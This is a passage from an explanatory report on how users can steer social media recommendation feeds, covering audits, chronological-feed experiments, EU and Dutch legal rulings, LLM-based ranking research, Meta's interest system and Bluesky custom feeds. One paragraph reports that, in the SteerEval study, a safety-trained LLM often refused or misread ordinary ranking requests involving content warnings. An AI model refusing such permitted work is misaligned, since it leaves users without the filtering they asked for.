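Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop objecting and start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more of the topic than one that kept objecting. This happened in five of fifteen runs after "Not interested" and in eleven of fifteen after skipping. Relapses were least common for betting.

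Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics can return within minutes after a user stops pressing "Not Interested". However, the accounts studied also watched every video on the topic that came up, which is a strong signal of renewed interest. A quick return suits someone who has changed their mind about cooking, but it undoes a deliberate decision by someone trying to give up betting. Their viewing records look the same, so the system could distinguish them only if users could mark a request as lasting.

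Audits of this kind go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found significant changes. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed. Data obtained under EU privacy law also suggested that TikTok may disregard explicit actions in some audit set-ups, which could make a working button look ineffective. This is less of a concern for Kaplan and colleagues, who did detect an effect, but they too warn that real users' experience may differ.

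### How many people find and use controls

Many people don't know that these buttons exist. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube users in the country. The last two columns of the table cover only people who knew of the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those who had used the button to remove such recommendations.

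| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

Almost everyone knew about "Dislike", one of the weaker methods in both audits, while only about a third knew about "Don't recommend channel". Users rated the channel button highest, perhaps because its effect is the easiest to check, since they can see whether the channel comes back. The results of Mozilla's own survey of 2,758 people were more negative. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% felt the controls had made no difference.

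In the survey, four-fifths of people who knew about a button had used it, while on most platforms no more than a few percent of users touch such controls. Both figures can be right because the survey covered people with a reason to use the button and asked whether they had ever done so. Someone who pressed it once two years ago counts as a user in the survey but hardly appears in a platform's data.

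Design accounts for some of the low use of these controls. TikTok puts "Not interested" behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu, and YouTube puts its version behind a three-dot menu. Mozilla's extension needed a single click, and people who had its button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people pressed the button constantly. Without the heaviest users, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. People with the button watched no fewer videos, so YouTube could apparently make feedback easier without reducing viewing.

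Most of Mozilla's volunteers never rejected a video, although they had installed an extension designed for doing so. Liu and colleagues point out that the buttons only work on recommendations that have already appeared, so people who find some material distressing have to see it before they can object.

Turning personalised ranking off takes one decision instead of many, and more people may be willing to make it. In a 2023 survey of active American X users, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 24% said they were using the chronological feed, though the algorithmic one was the default. They were slightly older than the other respondents, used X more often and were more likely to use it for news.

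### What changes when ranking goes back to newest first

The chronological feed is the simplest change of objective, and researchers have tested it in large randomised experiments. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. The time they spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

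Turning off ranking had mixed effects on what people saw. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Content from untrustworthy sources probably increased partly because turning off ranking removes the whole value formula, including any penalties for low quality, and leaves only the user's choice of accounts.

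Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Everyone in the experiment had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so it could only measure the effect of turning the algorithm off. The result alone therefore doesn't establish that the choice of ranking matters little for attitudes.

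Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid participants to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

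| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

For people who had been on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on a combined index. Their views shifted on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For people who had been on the algorithmic feed, turning it off changed the same index by 0.02 SD and lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, but these effects were not statistically significant. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

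Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this difference to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would have appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in those chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had added while it was on.

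This mechanism would also explain the lack of effects on Facebook and Instagram. Switching to a chronological feed changes the order of posts but keeps the list of followed accounts, which the algorithm helped to build. To undo the algorithm's influence, users would also have to review whom they follow.

Another possible explanation is that people who had already chosen the chronological feed respond differently to new content. Adjusting for their age, education and other recorded traits cannot rule this out. Most participants reported their own compliance, and the political direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023. The finding that turning the algorithm off did little is the better supported of the two findings, because it comes from three times as many people and agrees with the result from Meta's platforms.

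None of this shows which feed people prefer. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being in either direction, but they asked about life in general rather than the feed. The closest evidence is the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but preferred the chronological ones on politics. A person could reasonably want a ranked feed for entertainment and a chronological one for news, and a single switch for the whole app doesn't allow that.

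### Legal duties to offer a choice

Article 27(3) of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with several ranking options to let users choose an option and change it at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This option need not be chronological, since a list of the most popular posts in a country would also avoid profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that users should also be able to turn off profiling for advertisements, because recommender systems select those too.

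These articles concern switches, and neither sets a standard for how well "Not interested" must work. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers behind the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a dark pattern, a design that misleads users, and so breaches the DSA anyway. Such a case would be difficult to make against TikTok, because the audit's results were mixed and the button usually reduced the unwanted topic.

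The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits, but auditors have used very different tests. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that the accounting firm EY examined YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was "directly and easily accessible", which does not establish that the feed stays on the setting the user chose.

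A Dutch court took a different view of Meta's design. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, joined other European organisations in a complaint to the Irish regulator in April 2025, then sued Meta in Amsterdam. Meta offered a chronological feed, but the option was hard to find and the app returned users to the profiled feed after they closed it. On 2 October 2025, the District Court gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of feed persist when they move to another section or reopen the app. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also called for an easily accessible option on the home and reels pages, and set a fine of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for failing to comply. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands.

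The judges cited the Dutch election on 29 October as one reason for the short deadline. Meta told the news agency AFP that it fundamentally disagreed and would appeal, according to SpaceDaily. In late October it won a limited postponement (Bits of Freedom, 2025), and in January 2026 it changed the interface for Dutch users. On 10 March the Court of Appeal also ruled for Bits of Freedom, and Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports that the court doubled the maximum fine to €10 million.

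Bits of Freedom then spent months using Facebook and Instagram to check whether Meta was obeying the orders. In August it described this work in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026). DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the October decision the first of its kind, because a private organisation enforced the rule through a national court without waiting for a regulator. Both rulings came in preliminary proceedings, so a full trial could still reach another result. They do treat a setting that resets itself as a breach, and a switch ought to keep the user's choice.

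Teenagers in the United States will get a similar option as a result of a legal settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a case in which 29 state attorneys general alleged that it had failed to protect young users. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the first measures, which Instagram is introducing in December. Users aged 13 to 17 will be able to opt out of recommendations and make the main feed, Reels or both chronological. The ranked feed remains the default, and users who opt out can still open it.

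Parents who supervise a teenager's account will also be able to make the chronological feed the default. The setting then reflects the parent's preference, which may differ from what the teenager would choose on reflection.

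## Setting a feed's goals in words or values

Someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a convertible can't tell the system whether they are tired of the cousin or of convertibles, but they could explain this in a sentence. They could also ask for qualities that no topic menu lists, such as posts that are "funny and witty but not mean", and for material that has never appeared in their feed. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can rate how well a post matches a request. Doing this for millions of posts in the time a feed takes to load is harder, and finding out whether the feed changed as the user asked is harder still.

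### From a request to a ranking

The value formula needs a number for every post, whereas a request is a sentence that may apply to thousands of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, bridge the gap with a prediction, *v*, of how satisfied a particular user would be with a particular item, given what they asked for. The prediction joins the formula as one more term:

score = ordinary score + w × v

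The weight *w* sets how much the request counts relative to everything else. The ordinary score stays in because people put only a small part of their preferences into words. For example, a user who asks for funny posts still wants them in a language they can read.

An LLM could estimate *v* by reading every item, but a platform with a billion posts would then need a billion LLM judgements for each new request. Carroll and colleagues do the expensive reading in advance and on a sample, using films instead of posts:

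1. One LLM looks at users of the MovieLens film site and writes requests they might plausibly make. The requests fall into ten categories, including passing moods, lasting rules and hopes for self-improvement.
2. A second LLM scores how well randomly chosen films satisfy each request. This produced 220,000 scored examples.
3. A pair of cheaper models learns to reproduce those scores. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a summary of the film. Training adjusts both until multiplying the lists position by position, and adding up the products, gives roughly the score the LLM gave.
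4. The platform computes every item's list ahead of time. When a user types a request, it computes one new list and compares it with the stored ones by simple arithmetic.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for humour and one for meanness. "Funny but not mean" might become (1, −1), and *v* would be a post's humour minus its meanness. In the table, *w* is 1.

| Post | Humour | Meanness | Fit with the request (v) | Ordinary score | New score |
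|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gentle joke | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The cruel joke ranked first under the ordinary formula, but the request moves the gentle one to the top. Real embeddings are much longer, and their positions don't have such clear labels.

Because the comparison takes so little compute, a platform can run it on the whole catalogue when it gathers candidates, not only on the shortlist it later ranks. Re-ranking alone can't help a user who wants gentle jokes if the shortlist contains none.

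Carroll and colleagues found that adding the two scores directly worked poorly because the scores had very different spreads. They got better results by ranking all the films on each score separately and combining the ranks.

They first tested the method in simulation. An LLM played a user trying to turn one person's film recommendations into another's, with up to three attempts at wording a request. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap between the two sets of recommendations. Adding written requests reduced the remaining gap by about 30% for pairs of people with similar recommendations and by up to 45% for pairs with very different ones.

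They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for good recommendations with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests, in varying order.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Could control the recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Found it easy to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
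| Satisfied with the recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" marks were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate drop in engagement. The participants were also film enthusiasts, and the researchers knew some of them. They were looking for something to watch, which is when people are most ready to describe what they want, while someone opening a social feed may have no request in mind.

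Films also suit the method because LLMs are trained on a lot of text about most well-known ones. For a post written five minutes ago, there is no such text for the model to have learned from. The method scores each item separately, so it can't follow a request about the feed as a whole, such as half of one kind and half of another.

### Topics and values

A user might ask a feed for a topic, such as more pottery, or for an attitude, such as "funny but not mean." Two posts about the same election can express completely different attitudes. Topics are easier to check, because most people will agree on whether a video shows pottery but may well disagree on whether a joke is mean.

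*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests letting users steer a feed by the values its posts express. It uses 19 basic human values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads each post and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by the weights. A post rated 6 for caring gains six points if the user weights caring at 1 and loses six if the user weights it at −1. The ordinary value formula is also a weighted sum, but it uses predicted reactions instead of expressed values, and the user doesn't choose the weights.

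The scheme depends on the model's ratings being reasonable. The researchers compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. On average, the model's ratings were 0.95 points from the human consensus, while an individual person's ratings were 1.07 points from the consensus of the others. The model was therefore about as accurate as a single human reader, though an error of about one point is large on a six-point scale.

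In the first experiment, 141 X users completed a questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds. In each of four trials, participants compared two unlabelled lists of 20 posts drawn from the same pool of about 270. One list followed X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the person held strongly, with a different value in each trial. Participants chose which list contained more content reflecting that value. They were correct in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people were right all four times, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

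Some values were much easier to spot than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time and by universal concern, meaning equality and justice for everyone, 89% of the time. They recognised independence of action 62% of the time and "interpersonal conformity", or avoiding upsetting others, 47% of the time, which is no better than chance, though only 17 people had that trial. Some of these ideas are hard to convey in a line of text. X's own ranking may also have made some feeds harder to tell apart. The posts it ranked highly were already strongest on pleasure and novelty, so a feed ranked for novelty would look much like the one people had.

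In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Among the 47 people free to move all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's was only 0.06, so the feed had changed a great deal even when people could barely tell which one was theirs. Someone who sets several values at once would therefore struggle to notice if a platform ignored some of them.

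People may also recognize a value in their feed without being satisfied with the feed. The experiments show that the ranking carried out a stated value, but not whether people would rather read the result. In the full-slider group, 94% of people chose weights that at least leaned towards their questionnaire answers, but the average correlation was only 0.39. What people value in life may differ from what they want to read about.

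### Requests that language-based systems fail to follow

Most demonstrations of written control use well-known categories such as film genres, which an ordinary menu could handle. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested harder requests. It used 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people report whether a film contains material that upsets some viewers, and included 19 genres for comparison.

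An LLM wrote a short profile of each MovieLens user from 50 films they had rated. The researchers added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of one topic, then had the system rank 100 films, half of which contained that topic. They measured the chance that a random film with the topic would rank above a random film without it. If a request for less of the topic works, that chance should fall.

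They compared two ways of ranking films. In one, an LLM read the profile and each film's description and predicted a score. In the other, a standard embedding model turned both texts into lists of numbers, and the system ranked each film by how similar its list was to the profile's.

| Request | LLM scoring | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| More of a topic | +0.048 | +0.064 |
| Less of a topic | −0.027 | +0.047 |

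When Zhou and colleagues tested embeddings, asking for less of a topic produced more of it. They suspect that any mention of a topic, positive or negative, makes a profile more similar to films about it. If so, asking a feed for posts that are "not mean" would bring in mean ones. CTRL-Rec also uses embeddings, but trains them on LLM judgements of requests that include exclusions, which should help them handle "not" correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models, so their result is a warning about the simplest way to build such a feature.

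LLM scoring moved films in the right direction, but only slightly. If films with a topic outranked the others half the time, asking for less of that topic would lower that to about 47%. Requests about genres had about four times as much effect as requests about content warnings. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect (−0.001).

Asking for less of the content covered by a warning had little effect, mainly because the LLM lacked information about the films. A film's short description seldom mentions what happens to a dog, for example. When the researchers added the relevant fact to each description, the effect grew tenfold, from −0.017 to −0.172. The LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, and a current model would have more information about famous films. It would still need to process the video or text of a new post to identify what is in it.

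Safety training caused a different failure. Of the 128 warnings common enough to test, Zhou and colleagues dropped 53 because the LLM often refused or misread the request, especially when a profile called for more content that was graphic or prejudiced. People who want to avoid distressing material have the strongest reason to describe what they want in words instead of pressing a button, yet their requests were among those the systems followed worst.

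### When people don't know what to ask for

A system could follow a description perfectly and still disappoint the person who wrote it if they left out something they cared about. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* calls this the articulation gap. People who ask for "funny posts" or "important news" tend to picture good examples and forget the cases they would want to exclude.

The proposed remedy is a three-stage interview in which an LLM asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what qualities its posts should have, such as tone or level of detail. After each answer, the person says whether the preference is mild, ordinary or essential. The LLM turns the conversation into a written specification, with examples of posts to favour and avoid. A broad filter then removes irrelevant posts, and a second pass scores the rest. The researchers separated filtering from scoring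 because, with a combined prompt, posts on forbidden topics sometimes scored highly for being good in other ways.

They tested this on posts from Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. Half then had the interview. The others wrote a second description after reading the considerations the interviewer would have raised. Everyone rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds without knowing which was which.

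| Second feed came from | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in their interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed based on their own first description. Written guidance made no significant difference, so neither a second try nor a checklist can explain the gain.

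The improvements often came from asking one obvious question. One participant asked for live sports scores without saying which sports, and the first feed was mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked, the participant named the main American football, basketball and baseball leagues, and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was.

Nearly three in ten still preferred their original feed. Many of them found the interview version repetitive. In other cases, the 20,000 stored posts could not meet the specification. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer after the interview because the added preferences diluted the main one. The interview also seems to have made people more demanding, since those interviewed gave lower ratings even to posts based on their first description. A platform that judged the method by raw ratings might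 conclude that it had made things worse.

The author of a long specification also can't easily see which line caused a bad result. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a Bluesky tool to address this problem. An LLM labels posts by topic and translates a typed request into proposed rules, such as hiding a keyword or raising a topic's priority. Each rule takes effect only after the user accepts it, and the user can inspect, pause or delete it later. A fixed procedure ranks the posts, so the same rules always give the same order.

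Seven people tried an early version, and ten compared three versions of the finished tool with different amounts of control. Four of the ten found one of the simpler versions more demanding because it gave them less help when something went wrong, so more controls did not reliably feel like more work. The most useful addition was a set of labels inside each post. Someone who saw a post about podcasts and Elon Musk could use the labels to ask for more podcasts and less Elon Musk.

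No version could handle some of the participants' wishes. One participant wanted opinion columns but pointed out that they rarely contain the word "opinion". Others wanted the feed to account for whether they trusted a source. Six of the ten wanted more variety, which depends on the whole feed and so can't be set by a rule about individual posts. One wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

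Goyal and colleagues also describe "preference debt". Each quick press of a button stores a rule, and the rules eventually combine in ways the user never intended, and somebody then has to clean them up. The groups were tiny and came mostly from university channels, so the results are weak evidence about the public. The findings still suggest that a platform should show people what it has recorded about them as well as give them a box to type in.

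### Your Algorithm, and how Meta's system infers interests

Meta has built such a display for Instagram. The feature, called Your Algorithm, lists topics the system infers a user likes, and the user can add or remove topics. Meta began testing it on Reels in October 2025, as Social Media Today reported, and opened it to all US users in December, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

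Meta's text network, Threads, added a different feature in February 2026. A user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request adjusts their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply the same preferences to their own feeds. This works well for following a basketball game, but less well for someone who wants fewer posts about dieting and would rather not say so publicly.

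In October, Facebook began letting people type plain-language requests to a chatbot for its main feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, also reports that Facebook may now ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The person with the cousin could then explain which of the two was the problem.

Your Algorithm runs on a system called CLEAR, which Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) built at Meta and describe in unusual detail in *CLEAR*. An LLM reads a condensed record of what a person has recently watched and done, and proposes interests in ordinary words. The record covers a range of subjects so that a single evening's viewing doesn't dominate it.

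The system then checks each proposed interest against the person's history, since an LLM can easily write a plausible interest the person doesn't have. It discards any interest supported by fewer than three videos, which makes the profile more reliable but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared the results with a reference profile written by an LLM. Compared with having no minimum, requiring three videos raised the share of interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of the reference they covered from 46.2% to 28.7%.

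Meta generates the proposals with a small, three-billion-parameter model that it trained for this task. The model's first ten proposals were slightly better than those of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when compared with lists that users had confirmed and completed themselves. Gemini was clearly better on complete profiles, but cost about 216 times as much to run.

Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to review 7,261 of the displayed interests, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it, 29% reflected a passing interest, and 21% were of no interest to them. In the first group, which made up nearly 5% of the total, the system had correctly recorded what people watched but drawn the wrong conclusion about what they wanted. More viewing data would not necessarily fix these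 errors.

The 88.5% figure covers only the interests the panel showed, so it doesn't account for any the system missed. People can also agree that they have an interest while wanting to see less of it.

### What happens after an edit

Guo and colleagues store a user's edits separately from the model's inferences, and the edits take precedence. An inferred interest may disappear when the behaviour behind it fades, but one the user adds stays until they remove it. If someone deletes reality TV from the list and then watches an episode, the system should not add it back.

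A newly added interest, such as painting, needs no supporting history. The request passes through several stages on its way to the feed:

- **Finding videos.** The system searches for the words themselves and for close variations, and uses embeddings to find videos on similar subjects. If the person has watched painting videos before, it also looks for others that appeal to the same viewers. A separate model can propose further candidates. All of them must pass a check that they are on topic.
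- **Ranking.** A temporary bonus helps the new videos compete with those for which the system has years of evidence about the user.
- **Reserved slots.** The system can set aside a few of the top positions for videos that match a recent request, so that at least some appear however they score.
- **Limits on flooding.** If every match received a bonus, painting might take over the feed. A running counter records how much of each interest the person has recently seen, including ordinary recommendations that happen to match. A high count reduces further promotion. As the count decays, the system looks for fresh videos again.

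Updating that counter continuously instead of daily and retuning the limits reduced Meta's measure of days with flooding by 15.4% in a six-day experiment. The user's responses to the new videos also enter the ordinary training data, so the main recommender gradually learns about the interest.

On an average day, 79.6% of a user's new requests produced at least one matching video later the same day, among people who watched more than ten further videos after asking. One matching video is an easy standard to meet, but two other measures suggest that the feed usually did more than that. For 82.6% of eligible users with a requested interest, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations. A separate AI model analyzed a sample of the videos themselves and classified 87.2% as on topic.

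Some of these requests would have succeeded without special treatment, because a recommender sometimes shows painting videos anyway. To measure what the system contributed, Guo and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one adds. They randomly assigned Instagram users to the full system or to versions with progressively more parts switched off.

| Part removed, in order | Fall in requests met the same day |
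|---|---|
| Ranking bonus | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved slots | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of these | 33.5 points |

After switching off the reserved slots, they also switched off the filters for unwanted topics, which made no measurable difference to requests for more of something. The order in which parts are switched off affects how much of the total loss is attributed to each. A ranking bonus does little if the search hasn't found any painting videos for it to promote, so switching off the search first might have shown a larger loss from the search and a smaller one from the bonus.

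The total is solid evidence that the feed is steerable. Together with the 79.6%, it also implies that about 45% of requests would have been met on the day they were made even if the system had ignored them. This is only an estimate, because the experiment defined success a little more narrowly and the two numbers can't be subtracted exactly.

Requests to see less of a topic are harder to satisfy fully. Meta already filtered out videos on topics that users had removed. In a further randomised experiment, also ranking similar videos lower made removed topics 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day and 24% less likely after 28 days. Guo and colleagues report only these relative changes, so their figures don't show how often removed topics still come back.

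### Whether people liked what they had asked for

Guo and colleagues compared videos that matched a requested interest with the other recommendations shown to the same group of people.

| Measure | Requested interests, compared with other recommendations |
|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55%, against 9.90% |
| Positive presses of content controls for each negative one | 6.44, against 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more |
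| Viewing time per video shown | 10% less |

When people gave an opinion on the requested videos, it was more often favorable, but they also stopped watching those videos sooner. This resembles the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, in which people were less likely to choose articles that matched their ideals but felt better off for having read them. More ordinary explanations also fit. The system has little information about a person's taste in a new subject, so the first painting videos it picks may be poor choices. The reserved slots may also let in videos that the ranking would have rejected.

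The comparison can't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody randomly assigned videos to be requested or unrequested. The two groups may differ in subject, length, age and position in the feed. If people tend to request subjects that creators cover in short clips, requested videos would get less viewing time even if every clip were welcome. Likes may also differ by subject. Guo and colleagues also compared requested videos with those people found through Instagram's search, and the requested ones did better on every measure, with 1.9 times the likes and 26% more viewing time.

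Meta could get a better answer from the experiment it has already run. Because it randomly chose whose requests the system acted on, it could ask both groups whether their time had been well spent and check who came back the following month. The published results cover only whether users received videos that matched their requests.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

CLEAR adds to Meta's existing rankers without replacing them. When a user adds painting as a topic, this changes which videos are ranked and gives some of them a temporary boost. The usual value formula still strongly influences which painting videos come first, using predictions such as whether the user will finish the video and watch another. Someone who is tired of the most gripping videos on every subject can't ask for predicted viewing time to count for less. Users also can't see the formula's weights, and Meta says that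 the models and the information they use change frequently.

The panel also works mainly in topics. Its matching model checks what a video is about, and the published tests don't cover anything like "funny but not mean". Instagram users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* when the feature reached the main feed. This may be the most common complaint that a topic list can't express, since it concerns where posts come from.

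The research systems give users more control. The value sliders replace the platform's formula with the user's weights, but only within a pool of posts that X has already chosen. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let each user set *w*, which determines how far a request overrides their past behaviour. In CLEAR, Meta sets the size of the bonus, the number of reserved slots and the point at which a subject has had enough exposure.

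## Custom feeds made by third parties

Middleware is independent software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or filters what they see. The platform still stores the posts and connects people, but users choose who ranks the posts. Meta's Your Algorithm, by contrast, passes users' requests to a ranking system that Meta designs and can change. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, adds in *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* that users should be able to combine services from several middleware providers.

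An outside ranker doesn't have to share the platform's interests. A platform that sells advertising gains when people stay longer, while a scientific society might run a feed only to help its members find new papers. Daphne Keller, an internet law specialist at Stanford, imagines a family-friendly Facebook from Disney and a fact-checking layer from a trusted news provider (Keller 2021, in *The Future of Platform Power*). Users who pick Disney's version get Disney's judgement, which may also differ from their own. But they can avoid the platform's value formula altogether, which they can't do with a list of topics.

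### Two routes to the idea

In *Protocols, Not Platforms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2019), the technology writer Mike Masnick proposed that social media work more like email. Email runs on protocols, shared technical rules that any program can follow, so someone who leaves Gmail can still write to everyone who stays. That gives Google a reason to treat its users well. Under Masnick's proposal, many companies and groups would offer competing filters for one shared pool of posts. He expected most people to pick a filter from an organisation they trust and perhaps adjust it, because few would want to write their own rules.

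That December, Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited the essay when he announced a team called Bluesky to explore such a protocol, as Masnick (2019) recounted in Reason magazine. Bluesky later became a separate social network, and Masnick now sits on its board.

A Stanford working group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was worried about the power of a few companies over political speech. As Fukuyama (2021) explains in *The Future of Platform Power*, part of the same exchange of essays as Keller's, the group proposed moving the moderation of political content from Facebook, Google and Twitter to competing middleware companies. The group wanted the law to make platforms open up, whereas Masnick hoped they would do so because policing speech had become costly and thankless.

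### How a Bluesky feed works

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call them the first large-scale example of middleware for ranking. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, sets out the process:

1. An outside service subscribes to the "firehose", a live stream of public events such as new posts and likes. It stores the posts it may need and can usually delete them after 48 hours.
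2. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky sends the service a signed request that identifies the reader.
3. The service applies its rule and returns an ordered list of post identifiers, with no text or pictures.
4. Bluesky looks up each post, adds the text, images and author's name, and displays the result like any other feed.

A browser extension can only rearrange posts that the platform has already selected. A Bluesky feed can draw on every public post.

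The rule can be very short. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed* describes a first attempt at a triathlon feed, which accepted any post containing "triathlon" or "swimbikerun". Here is how that rule would treat four invented posts:

| Post | Rule accepts it | About the sport |
|---|---|---|
| "Finished my first triathlon today!" | Yes | Yes |
| "Getting three kids to school is a triathlon" | Yes | No |
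| "Brick session: 40 km ride, then a 5 km run" | No | Yes |
| "Rain again" | No | No |

The service would return the identifiers of the first two posts, newest first. One of those posts is off topic, and the rule misses the third post, which is relevant. The real feed had both problems. Adding "brick" would catch the training session but might also bring in posts about building walls. Some creators drop keywords and accept posts only from approved accounts, and Bluesky's guide suggests that a language model could classify posts by topic instead.

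Both kinds of feed show everyone the same posts. The For You feed, which a developer known as Spacecowboy runs independently of Bluesky, is personalised. It finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they liked. Anyone can change the feed's settings and see the effect on the *Bluesky For You feed playground*, a public website. One setting divides a post's score by its popularity raised to a chosen power. Suppose post X has a score of 12 and a popularity of 400, while post Y has a score of 6 and a popularity of 25. With a power of 0.5, each score is divided by the square root of the post's popularity, so X falls to 12/20 = 0.6 and now ranks below Y, which falls to 6/5 = 1.2.

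### What the service can see about the reader

Each request identifies the reader, so the service can look up the account's public data, including the accounts it follows and the posts it has liked. Until October 2025, the service could not tell whether someone had liked a post in its feed or elsewhere on Bluesky. Since then, according to *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026), Bluesky has sent feed builders private records of what readers do with posts in their feeds. Builders don't have to accept these records, which AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds* says include likes, reposts and shares.

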